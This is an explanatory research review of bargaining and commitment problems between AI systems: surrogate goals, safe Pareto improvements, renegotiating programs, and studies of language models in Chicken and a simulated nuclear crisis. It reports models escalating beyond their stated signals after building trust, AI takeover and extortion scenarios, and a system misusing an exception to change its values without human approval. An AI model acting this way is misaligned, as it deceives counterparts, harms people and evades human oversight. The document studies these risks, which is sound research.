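- Under Nash's rule, each gets 5, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product of their gains.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.75, because each is then getting 62.5% of its maximum of 10 or 6.

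If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A will ask for 6.25, and B will regard this as bullying. With random refusal, B would accept 80% of the time. If both have bound themselves to punish any departure from their own solution, they will fight every time, even though both solutions are impartial. This can happen to people too. One reader of Kokotajlo's post knew of groups who had studied these ideas and still had lasting conflicts because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

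### Can an agent keep an open mind without being exploited?

The two systems might have avoided the fight if each had thought of the other's solution before binding itself. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a way to correct such oversights. When an agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, it estimates what probability it should have given that possibility at the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best under this corrected prior. This differs from ordinary learning, in which an agent revises the probabilities of possibilities it had already considered.

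The post illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken in which A moves first and can predict B perfectly. B assumes that A will respond sensibly to B's policy. B reasons that if it would go straight even after seeing A do so, A will foresee this and swerve, giving B a payoff of 1. B therefore plans to go straight even if A does. But then A goes straight, and B realises for the first time that some drivers go straight whatever they predict.

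Let p be the probability that B should have given to meeting such a driver. With the payoffs of the running example, standing firm was worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p and yielding was worth −1, so standing firm was the better policy only if p was below 2/11, or about 18%. If B decides that p should have been 30%, it swerves, whereas an agent that ignored the new possibility would crash.

An ordinary driver can exploit this open-mindedness. If A predicts that going straight will make B think of stubborn drivers and swerve, A will go straight even though it isn't stubborn, and B will get −1 instead of 1. B could protect itself by refusing to change its policy when the change would make it exploitable, but it would then crash into drivers who really are stubborn. The post shows that an agent can't always have both the best policy by its corrected prior and complete protection from exploitation.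 The post favors the best policy, even though the agent will sometimes lose to a bluff.

DiGiovanni accepts that this would help agents that clash only because one of them overlooked a reasonable idea of fairness, but not agents that understand each other's ideas and still expect to gain by insisting on their own. Soto similarly thinks open-mindedness helps agents choose better partial commitments but does not remove the trade-off between learning and strategic strength.

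### Would the AI systems that people build reason this way?

Even if there is a good policy, AI systems may not follow it. Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would handle these situations well, but he was less confident about the systems developers will actually build. A developer who asked experts for a theory of rationality would probably get causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or standard game theory, all of which can lead an agent to give in to a committed opponent. An AI system might also pick up such habits early in development and make binding commitments before outgrowing them.

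Training may also favor causal decision theory. DiGiovanni cites research showing that some reinforcement learning methods, in which a system learns from rewards, produce agents that behave like causal decision theorists even when others can predict their actions. He also doubts that agents following the newer theories will gain more resources, since causal decision theorists can make useful commitments too.

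Wei Dai was more pessimistic than Kokotajlo. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and wasn't sure a good solution exists even in theory. He also thought people handle threats badly, so AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. People give in to bluffs, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and the heroes of popular films regularly yield to threats.

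Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet few people are kidnapped, because governments suppress the crime. A society of AI systems might likewise create and enforce rules against threats, even if many members would give in when threatened. Wei Dai answered that exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, but a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system that shares its goals and let that system take over.

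## Can failed threats be made less harmful without changing who gives way?

Policies of refusal are meant to deter threats, but they don't reduce the harm when deterrence fails. Another approach tries to reduce that harm without settling who gives way.

Making a crash milder can backfire. If both drivers fit padded bumpers that raise the crash payoff from −10 to −5, they go straight twice as often in the mixed equilibrium, and their average loss doubles. The padding helps only if the drivers keep behaving as if the crash payoff were −10. Each would then go straight 10% of the time and lose 0.05 on average.

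A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original bargaining strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes the idea roughly as making conflict less harmful while bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. For example, two AI systems that failed to agree could honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) suggests a lottery for a disputed territory, giving each side the same chance of getting it as it would have of winning the war.

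The coin toss described earlier is not safe in this sense. It is worth 0 to each driver, but a driver who expects the other to swerve expects to get 1 without it. If both expect to win, neither will agree to the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each driver also has a reason to claim to expect a win, whatever they believe.

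### How can a change be safe if nobody knows who will win?

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, imagine someone choosing which of several versions of Chicken two other people will play. In the running example, suppose a referee could halve every payoff and then add 1:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
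| **A goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | −4, −4 |

Both drivers do better in every cell of the new game than in the same cell of the original. Yet the two games are strategically identical, because halving a driver's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles that driver prefers. In the mixed equilibrium of both games, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. If the drivers would play both versions the same way, they should both prefer the new one, whichever of them was going to yield.

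The argument assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, and that losing an option that was always worse than another doesn't change how they play. Neither assumption requires predicting who wins. Finding a real arrangement that improves the payoffs like this is harder.

### Surrogate goals

One such arrangement gives an agent something harmless to defend. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the general theory in 2022.

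A surrogate goal is an added goal that an agent defends as it would its real goal, although its principal (the person or firm it acts for) loses nothing if the surrogate goal is thwarted. In Baumann's example, Alice worries about death threats, so she makes herself also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses to give in and he carries out that threat, she is still alive.

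In the extortion game, A demands 5 and threatens damage that would cost B 20 and A 2. Suppose B's AI agent gives in half the time. B tells the agent to treat A burning 2 of A's own money exactly as it would treat the damage.

| | If B's agent gives in | If B's agent refuses | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threatens to do the damage | 5, −5 | −2, −20 | 1.5 | −12.5 |
| A threatens to burn 2 | 5, −5 | −2, 0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

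B's expected loss falls by four fifths and A loses nothing. But B still pays half the time, so the surrogate goal does not stop the extortion.

Since both threats are worth 1.5 to A, A has no reason to choose the harmless one. B can give A a reason by having its agent yield to that threat slightly more often. If the agent yields 51% of the time, A expects 1.57 from threatening to burn money, and B expects −2.55. B could also choose a surrogate threat that A would lose slightly less by carrying out than the real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the agent doesn't need new desires for this, as long as it concedes to harmless threats about as often as it would to equally credible harmful ones.

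A surrogate threat that cost A far too little would attract extortionists. If A had to burn only 0.5, threatening would be profitable whenever B gave in more than 9% of the time, down from 29%. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) studies the same problem using Nash's bargaining rule. Under that rule, B's payment in the extortion game would rise from 9 to 9.5 if the surrogate threat cost A only 1.

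If the surrogate threat costs A too much, A may punish B for adopting the goal, and would target something B really cares about. Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard because the cost of making a platinum sphere changes with mining technology and varies between threateners. In a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann named private information as a key obstacle, because the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

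The choice of surrogate goal matters in other ways too. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so Alice can otherwise live as before. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both that goal and her original goal of staying alive. It also helps if she dislikes larger spheres more, because an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. A death threat against Alice also frightens her relatives, but if each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make the sphere frightens only Alice.

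### Would others believe it, and would the agent keep it?

A chooses which threat to make based on what A believes about B's agent. If A thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff, A will threaten the real damage, and B is back at −12.5, no worse than before. Once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the goal can exploit it. Baumann therefore suggested announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. An extortionist who can simulate the system accurately could check for the goal directly.

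Yudkowsky had independently considered a similar idea and doubted that an agent would keep such a goal. If the only reason anyone would make the sphere is to extort Alice, she can protect herself by no longer caring about it. She might also add a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann replied that she could value keeping the goal, or follow a rule against changing it. Yudkowsky answered that an agent could get around such a rule, for example by changing how it makes decisions under extortion. He preferred a surrogate event that sometimes happens naturally and takes few resources to prevent, so that the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it.

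An updateless agent might not need a new goal. If the best policy is to take threats about the sphere seriously, the agent will follow that policy without wanting to prevent spheres for their own sake.

### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

Agents that can read each other's code could instead agree on what to do after their original plans collide. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct programs for this purpose, to be used in program games. Each contains a default program, which is what its owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. The program works as follows:

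1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides ran their defaults.
3. It looks up which improvement on that outcome each side would accept.
4. If both name the same improvement, it plays its part in it. Otherwise, it does what the defaults would have done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor. By default, A demands 50% of the influence, while B demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. If both submitted these defaults, B would trigger the device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but after the clash both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without the device. If the proposals match, this less destructive conflict takes place instead.

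Two programs of this kind never do worse than their defaults would have. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that a player loses nothing in expectation by converting its default into a renegotiating program, provided it is certain others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The two sides still have to name the same improvement, which can become another bargaining problem. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between A and B. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If A's assistant insists on slot 1 and B's insists on slot 2, they don't meet and both get 0. The assistants could easily repeat this disagreement when they renegotiate.

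DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both sides. A program can also adjust its set to the program it faces. Otherwise, the rule might pick an outcome the program included in case its opponent was stubborn, when a flexible opponent would have accepted a better one.

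They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, this lowest payoff is 1 for each player, so each does at least as well as in slot 3.

In Chicken, every outcome except the crash is efficient, so the guarantee is −1 instead of −10. A clash leaves neither driver worse off than if they had given way. If the programs share a random number, they can produce exactly this payoff by having both drivers swerve 90% of the time and crash the other 10%.

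Both players would do better by swerving for 0 than by crashing, but if A accepted a tie after a clash, B would get 0 by clashing and only −1 by giving way, so B would never give way. If B instead got −1 after a clash, clashing would be no better for B than yielding. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee more than this payoff.

The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently, can read each other's exactly, and use the same rule for picking from the overlap. It also assumes that a player accepts more outcomes when it expects to do equally well either way, and that each player is certain the other won't respond to this flexibility by accepting less. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider that belief reasonable because the added outcomes give the other side no incentive to become tougher.

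### Would cheaper conflict lead to higher demands?

The belief is harder to defend if agents choose their defaults knowing that a clash will do little harm. If each driver gets only −1 from a crash, giving way is never better than going straight. In the formula for the mixed equilibrium, each driver's chance of going straight rises to 100%. Each driver would then always get −1, which is ten times the average loss without the guarantee.

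The same problem could undermine surrogate goals. If B knows that A will only burn money, B would want its agent to refuse every surrogate threat, which saves 5 each time. A would then lose 2 whenever it made such a threat, so it would go back to threatening the damage.

A program can try to prevent this by renegotiating only with opponents that have not raised their demands in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to define that condition:

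- Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement.
- Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands the same as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side joins satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no protection from conflict.

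Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. If it is foreknowledge independence, an agent should probably adopt its surrogate goal before deciding how to respond to threats. It will then decide as an agent that stands to lose from a surrogate threat. If B chooses the policy afterwards, knowing that only A's money is at risk, B will be tempted to refuse too often.

The Center also lists weaknesses in the proof. An agent might react to a crude sign, such as whether its opponent renegotiates at all, and bargain harder if it does. One of the published algorithms offers its fallback outcome too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation, although making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely.

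### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation requires agents to read each other's programs, and surrogate goals require them to know what an agent really cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks for safe improvements that need neither. It studies promises about how the parties will behave. A court could enforce these promises because anyone watching can see whether the parties keep them.

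In the paper's main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each country can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement, and can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, including the other country's waters. A country that claims the whole seaway while its rival does not provokes international outrage and does badly. Both therefore claim only the disputed part, and their remaining choice, whether to send their navies, is a game of Chicken.

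If both claimed everything and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 is the highest possible, though neither country would claim everything without an agreement. The countries can use this outcome in a token game, in which each privately writes down "navy" or "announcement" and both then reveal their choices. Depending on what they wrote, they carry out a lottery that they agreed on beforehand:

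| What they wrote | Ordinary payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% joint control of the disputed part, 40% each for 8, −1 and −1, 8 |
| One "navy", one "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Two thirds 8, −1 and one third −1, 8 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% joint control, 50% war |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the ordinary payoff plus 2, so the two games have the same structure. The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4. The countries keep their own goals and have no reason to become more aggressive, because the rescaling reduces the gain from winning along with the harm from war. Others can use public random numbers to check that the countries followed the lottery.

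A token game of this kind can't help in the running example. In each of the three outcomes without a crash, neither driver can do better unless the other does worse, so each driver's payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 must stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so a crash still gives each driver −10.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agents that can credibly reveal what they would have done. Two drivers could then agree to swerve whenever both would otherwise have gone straight. But revealing this seems hard for people, because nobody else can inspect their plans. Players could also give up certain actions in advance, although it is computationally hard in general to decide whether any such disarmament would be a safe improvement.

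In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments. Payments between the two drivers don't help in the running example, but payments to and from an outsider can. The drivers each write down "swerve" or "straight" and agree that if both write "straight", both will actually swerve and each will pay 10 to whoever holds a certain contract. Otherwise they do what they wrote. Before playing, they sell the contract to an outsider and split the price.

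An outsider who expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium sees a 1% chance of receiving 20, and would pay up to 0.2 for it. If the outsider pays 0.2, each driver's payoff is 0.1 higher in every outcome, so the game has the same structure as before. Each driver's expected payoff rises from −0.1 to 0, and nobody crashes.

The buyer must have no influence over how the drivers play, and the drivers must not make other commitments before the sale. The price also has to stay hidden until after the game, because it could reveal what the buyer expects the drivers to do. The scheme also requires that the drivers can afford to lose as much in money as they would in a crash, which is implausible if a crash would kill them. Like a contract to obey a coin toss, it does not restrain a driver who throws away the steering wheel instead of signing.

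Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods that need no outsider on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments between the players made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. The payments also gave the players more to disagree about when choosing an improvement.

### Better than what?

A safe improvement may not be an agent's best choice. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for the approach. The 2022 theory shows that certain changes improve on the players' default strategies, but not why a player should choose an improved default over a different strategy altogether. In the extortion game, B's surrogate goal raises its expected payoff from −12.5 to −2.5. If B could instead deter A by committing to refuse all threats, it would get 0.

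One answer is to look for changes that improve on every possible strategy, so that it doesn't matter which one counts as the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for this with renegotiating programs, which can contain any default, including one that always refuses. Oesterheld discusses another answer, in which an agent first adopts a surrogate goal and then separately makes whatever other commitments seem best. If it then decides to refuse all threats and someone threatens the surrogate goal anyway, its principal loses nothing instead of 20. Baumann gave a similar reason for adopting surrogate goals before trying anything that threateners might punish.

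### Testing surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to harmless threats as it would to real ones. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported the first experiment on whether language models can do this. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas.

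The models' ordinary behaviour made the test difficult. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made it trivial to treat both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote instructions that made the models' responses more varied and told them not to give in to pointless threats. They then compared four methods:

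- *Simple prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to real ones.
- *The three-step method* first asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
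- *The three-step method with a trained translator* used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each scenario. They compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had given in to the real threat before they changed anything. They squared the difference for each scenario, so giving in 40% of the time instead of 50% would count as 0.01. They then averaged the squared differences and corrected for sampling error.

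Fine-tuning matched the original responses best. The three-step method was close behind, and simple prompting did far worse. The ranking was the same across models, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 scenarios. Models fine-tuned on their own responses did better than those fine-tuned on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues used another 1,216 scenarios to check whether models would go out of their way to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and simple prompting by a little over 5, or more than 10 when models answered without reasoning first. Simple prompting also lowered some scores on general ability tests,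 notably for Claude 3 Opus, mainly because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

An average squared difference counts giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, but the direction matters to a threatener. In the extortion game, A's expected payoff falls by 0.07 for every percentage point by which B's agent gives in less often. If the agent gives in to surrogate threats 3 points less often than to real ones, A does better by threatening the real damage. A developer should therefore make the agent give in to surrogate threats slightly more often than to real ones, or slightly reduce A's loss from using a surrogate threat. The experiment had no threatener, so it did not test whether one would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it.

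The models are also old. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Current models would probably follow a simple prompt more accurately, but they may be quicker to notice that a surrogate threat does no real harm, and so give in less often. The three-step method avoids this problem if the rewriting is good, because the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides how to respond.

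In real disputes, it won't always be clear what responding in the same way would mean. A firm facing a hostile advertising campaign could respond with its own advertisements, but it would have no comparable response to a threat to burn money.

### Will capable AI systems do this anyway?

AI systems powerful enough to fight catastrophic wars might discover safe Pareto improvements without help. Some critics also expect them to avoid such wars by refusing unfair demands just often enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that such systems will probably use safe improvements by default, but doesn't consider this certain enough given the stakes. It answers the point about unfair demands with DiGiovanni's objection to refusal policies, that an opponent may already have committed while expecting a different response.

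The Center is most concerned about "lock-out", in which early AI systems, or the people who oversee them, rule out safe improvements before anyone has thought about them. An AI system might hastily commit to a demand in a way that leaves no room for renegotiation. Developers could also cause lock-out with a sensible-looking safety rule, such as forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible, and expects this to add little risk. However, a system might misuse the exception to change its values for other reasons.

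In April 2026 the Center published a research agenda on these problems, following a workshop in February. One part is to test whether current models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, including when a user asks for them. The tests also look for models that:

- fail to suggest a safe improvement when one is clearly advisable
- misunderstand what counts as one, even after reading a definition
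- reject one because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives
- express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute
- commit themselves in a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The Center plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to subagents. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni sets out a workflow for this research and discusses which failures count as unambiguously bad. The Center wants to concentrate on clear mistakes because a model trained to be generally wary of commitments might put off those that a safe improvement requires.

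According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk has published a brief report on its first evaluations and is building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about safe improvements. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them, even with plenty of background material, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. The center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn about future models from today's. Very limited staff capacity is slowing the work.

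## What do language models do in Chicken and in simulated crises?

Most language models usually swerve in the plain game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ordinary Chicken and a version with a worse crash. The models read the rules in words and saw what had happened in every earlier round. The options had neutral labels, such as J and F, that did not hint at which was aggressive. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a risk-taking index, meaning they went straight in fewer than one round in eleven.

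The same models differed widely in games that test cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Eight models cooperated less than 30% of the time. Only five of the 25 models scored above the risk threshold in Chicken, so at least three of those eight were cautious in that game. This makes sense if those models were pursuing only their own payoff, since defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but going straight does not always do so in Chicken.

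Caution of this kind is easy to exploit. In the running example, a driver who goes straight 8% of the time falls just short of the 10% that would leave an opponent indifferent between going straight and swerving. An opponent who knew this would average 0.12 by always going straight, compared with −0.08 by swerving. The models could see their opponents' past moves, and many opponents were models that nearly always swerved, so some models probably passed up easy wins. We can't be sure, because the paper gives neither the payoffs for Chicken nor separate results for its two versions. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs.

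The models were also moderate in their demands. In one of the games, two players simultaneously name a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than 100. This resembles the two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60%. When the models played each other, their average demands in bargaining games were mostly between 32% and 51%, and the more cooperative models did not ask for less than the others. Two such demands would usually be compatible, though individual demands could still occasionally add up to more than the total.

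### Chicken told as a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neutral labels of simple games with realistic stories about the risks of AI, written by GPT-5.1. Of the 1,535 stories, 379 are games of Chicken. In one of these, the security chiefs of two payment networks discover that someone has altered their shared ledger. Each can report it or keep quiet. A chief who reports alone takes the blame and loses clients to the other, but if both keep quiet, the errors may spread until auditors discover the cover-up and both are ruined.

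Each model advised both sides in separate conversations, and Cobben and colleagues recorded how often its two answers produced the highest total payoff. That total always comes from both sides cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and usually from both swerving in Chicken.

| Model | Best joint outcome in Chicken | Best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 98% |
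| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% |
| Average of all 15 models | 77% | 47% |

The contrast between the two games is clearest in DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which almost never reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but nearly always avoided a crash in Chicken. Cobben and colleagues attribute the difference to the catastrophic payoff from a crash. But not every model was cautious, since Grok 4.1 Fast and the two Qwen models did much worse in Chicken than the rest.

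Cobben and colleagues describe the 77% as the share of cases in which both sides swerve, but the true share may be slightly lower. In a third of the Chicken stories, as in the running example, one side swerving produces the same total as both swerving, and the scoring rule would count either as a success.

Having each model play itself also makes the results look better than they would if different models played each other. A cautious model playing a copy of itself faces a cautious opponent, but it will lose to an aggressive one. Across all the games, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

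### What happens when a model hears that the other side will swerve?

Cobben and colleagues then tried five ways of improving the outcomes, each of which added a few sentences to the story. In one, the other side had sent a message saying what it intended to do. In another, the other side had signed a binding contract to do it, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. The promised action was always the fair and efficient one, which in Chicken is to swerve.

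Both additions led to many more crashes. Among the six models in this part of the study, 6% of games ended in a crash without either addition, compared with 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. With the payoffs of the running example, each driver's average loss would rise from 0.6 to 2.6 with messages and 3.8 with contracts.

The models had good reason to go straight, since that is the best reply to a driver who will swerve. A promise to give way helps in games where both sides want to match each other, but in Chicken it gives the other side a reason to go straight. The crashes happened because each side heard that the other would swerve, but neither was bound to do so, as both would have been under a real contract.

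The results for messages are more realistic, because two agents could easily send each other friendly messages and then both try to exploit them. The higher crash rate with contracts also suggests that the models considered a contract more reliable than a message. An agent has to understand this difference before an opponent can win by throwing away a steering wheel in front of it.

However, nobody tested whether a model swerves when told that the other side is bound to go *straight*. Cobben and colleagues could test this by changing a few words in their prompts. A model that responds correctly to a driver who must swerve would probably also respond correctly to one who must go straight, but it might refuse to swerve on principle, as some of the Berlin students did.

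The most effective of the five additions was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action. Across the six types of game, it raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, advice to swerve can fail if each side knows the other has received it too, since each would then do better to ignore it. The prompts avoided this problem by leaving out what the mediator had told the other side.

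### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three models in a much richer setting and found much more aggression. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

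In every turn, both leaders went through the same steps:

1. Each assessed the situation, including its own judgement and the other side's credibility.
2. Each predicted the opponent's next move.
3. Each declared what it intended to do, which Payne calls a signal.
4. Each chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's work on escalation. It runs from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each option had a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. Surrender is −95, returning to pre-crisis positions is 0, a full-scale conventional assault is 80, the first use of a nuclear weapon is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. The side that chose the higher option in a turn generally gained territory, and a lead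 of 5 points won the game.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models' reasoning also resembled Schelling's. They discussed commitment explicitly in most games, and Gemini described its own unpredictability as a useful tool.

| | Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | Action matched the signal | Action went further than the signal | Action fell short of the signal |
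|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 50% | 24% | 26% |

At the lower levels of the ladder, where little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

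Part of the contrast comes from how matches were measured. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal, and the lower options are much closer together than the higher ones. A leader who announced a full-scale conventional assault (80) and then declared that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125) would still count as keeping its word, while at higher levels a difference of a single step could count as a deception. But the measure doesn't explain why Claude's discrepancies at those higher levels were nearly all in the aggressive direction.

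These signals did not commit a leader to an action. Each side saw the other's signal only after the turn, together with the action the other had taken, so a signal could not make the opponent back down before it moved. It could still build or damage a leader's reputation for later turns.

### Did the threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. Most of these actions were threats or displays of force, since the nuclear part of the escalation ladder starts well below the use of a weapon. When a model used a nuclear weapon, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to Payne's main text, but 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix.

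Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Yet the success rates were almost the same, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude, so Claude's reputation for acting on its threats did little to make opponents back down immediately.

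Payne interprets these figures as a failure of deterrence, but to know whether the threats worked, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalate when nobody threatens them. The threats would have been quite effective if that rate were 10% of turns, but would have made de-escalation less likely if it were 40%.

No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

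A simpler explanation is that the rules of Payne's simulation favoured escalation. Territory went to whoever escalated further, so a leader who made a concession would lose ground to almost any other move. A driver who swerves in Chicken loses 1 but avoids losing 10, whereas a leader who gave way in the simulation avoided very little that counted towards the result. Nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces, but millions of deaths did not affect who won. The only outcome resembling a mutual crash was both sides choosing all-out nuclear war in the same turn, which never happened.

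If only the scoring counts, the simulation is therefore closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to Chicken, and Payne compares its structure to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that cared about the fictional victims would still have been playing something like Chicken, and would have lost to one that cared only about territory.

This is roughly what happened to GPT-5.2 in games with no deadline. Its opponents expected it to do what it said, but what it said and did was mostly restrained, so little deterred them from escalating. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer. Credibility doesn't help an agent win at Chicken if others are confident that it will swerve.

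### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side with more territory would win. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

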